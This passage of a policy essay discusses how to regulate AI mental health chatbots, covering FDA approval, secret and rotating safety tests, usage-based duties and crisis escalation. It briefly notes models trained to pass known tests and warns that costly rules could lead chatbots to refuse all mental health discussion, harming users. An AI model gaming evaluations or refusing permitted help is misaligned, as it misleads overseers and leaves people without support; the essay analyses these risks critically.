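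Federal approval would reward companies for producing the evidence that most apps lack. A company could also use one good trial to enter every state that accepted federal approval, as California would have under SB 903. An FDA advisory committee considered generative AI mental health devices in November 2025, and Jacobson testified before it. But approval is slow, and models change quickly. Kuta and colleagues collected their data in the winter of 2024 to 2025 and published in April 2026, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o. A company can also avoid the process by saying that it does not offer treatment, so a strict federal rule for therapy apps alone could cause the same displacement as a state ban.

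A testing requirement could cover both kinds of product. The tests would have to include long conversations, where an older Claude model failed far more often than on single messages. Grow Therapy tests its coach with a simulated client who asks about anxiety and gradually reveals taking more medication than a doctor prescribed. Companies would train their models to pass, so the state would need to keep some tests secret and replace them often. It would also need reports from real use, because a test can miss what happens over months. Vaile Wright of the APA suggested to the Associated Press that federal agencies require companies to track and report users' suicidal thoughts, and protect employees who expose bad practices.

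Duties based on how people use a product would address the main gap in the bans. Rinehart argued in an article for AEI, the American Enterprise Institute, that US law regulates by sector while AI systems cross the boundaries between sectors. The same assistant can act as both a tutor and a counselor. If a company's duties depended on how many people discuss their mental health with its product, it could not avoid them by removing the word "therapy" from its website. The companion-chatbot laws already work partly this way, because they impose a duty when a user talks about suicide, whatever the conversation was about before.

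If such duties begin only when a company knows how people use its product, the company has a reason not to find out, so regulators should also rely on independent surveys. If the duties cost too much, the cheapest way to comply may be to refuse to discuss mental health at all. That would have the effects on users reported in interviews about refusals.

A duty to escalate every crisis could also drive away the people it is meant to help. Varadarajan and colleagues found that the more serious participants' conditions were, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate a crisis. A rule that counted referrals would reward a company for showing the hotline number to someone who then closed the app. Regulators could instead ask companies to measure, with users' consent, how many people in crisis reached another person within a day or a week.
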